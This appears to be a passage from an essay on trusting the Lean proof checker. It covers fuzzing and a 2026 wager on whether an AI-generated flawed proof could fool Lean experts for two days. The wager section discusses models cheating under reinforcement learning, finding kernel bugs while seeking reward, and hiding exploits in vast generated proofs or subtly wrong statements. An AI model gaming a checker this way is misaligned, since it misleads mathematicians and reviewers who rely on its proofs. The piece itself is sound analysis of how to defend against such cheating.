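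Fuzzing can't guarantee that a program has no bugs, and Donaldson points out that the number it finds depends as much on how reliable the program already was as on the quality of the search. Random changes to a file are also unlikely to produce the hash collisions that the exploits against Lean's equality cache needed. The AI searches of 2026 did better because the models could read the kernel's code.

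Precise input formats also help with fuzzing. A fuzzer for a complicated format has to generate valid files, or the program will reject most of them early. Donaldson's group wrote a formal model of the control-flow rules in SPIR-V, a language for graphics programs. They used it to generate valid test programs whose correct behavior they knew in advance, and found previously unknown bugs in several vendors' compilers. A grammar written to follow LangSec's rules could similarly generate test inputs for a proof checker, but it would only ensure that the proofs were well-formed. Deciding which of them are valid would still take a second checker.

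Donaldson adds in a footnote that he is "not fully sold" on how dangerous bugs in verification tools are. Two specialists have bet money on a version of that question for Lean.

### The wager

In September 2026, Max, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years, and Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, bet $256 on whether a flawed proof would survive expert scrutiny. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets these conditions:

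- It passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum.
- They need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed, either because it exploits a weakness in Lean or because the formal statement is subtly wrong.

Both think people will find more soundness bugs in Lean and that some capable model will cheat. They disagree about whether experts would be fooled for two days.

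Max expects reinforcement learning to produce models that cheat, since it has done so consistently elsewhere, and he doubts that reviewers can keep up. He wonders whether OpenAI's models found some of their Lean bugs while trying to earn a reward, rather than because someone had asked them to look. His experience in security has also taught him not to rule out strange attacks such as Rowhammer, in which a program flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells. Dullien's attacker, who could flip a single bit, was an idealized Rowhammer attacker.

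Thomas relies partly on the export format. Any exploit of a soundness bug that passes Comparator has to go through an exported file of declarations and terms. He describes this file as a narrow, inert channel, because it contains no executable code and an attacker can't use it to run any. Experts can therefore load a suspicious proof into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in as many ways as they like. For instance, the elaborator rejects the bad declaration in Kumar's Collatz file when someone writes it back out as source text. A short program could repeat this test on every declaration in a large proof and list the ones that fail.

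The text format didn't stop Kumar's file, but it did make the file safe to analyze, which is a different benefit from the one in the tables. LangSec recommends simple formats mainly to keep hostile input from doing damage. For proofs, a simple format also preserves the evidence when the checker has failed.

Kumar's file probably wouldn't have won the bet, since Max says any reviewer, including Claude, could find the cheat. Thomas worries more about size, because a small exploit is easy to audit in a short proof, but a model can hide the same exploit in 100 million lines of generated code. He also admits that his analysis barely covers theorem statements that are subtly wrong. Max could win with one of those even if every checker worked perfectly, so his winning wouldn't necessarily show a flaw in the kernel or the format.

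The condition about expert attention doesn't cover a more ordinary failure, in which nobody looks. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which around 45% (roughly 325) came with Lean code. By mid-November, according to Xena, nobody had systematically run the recommended tests on them.
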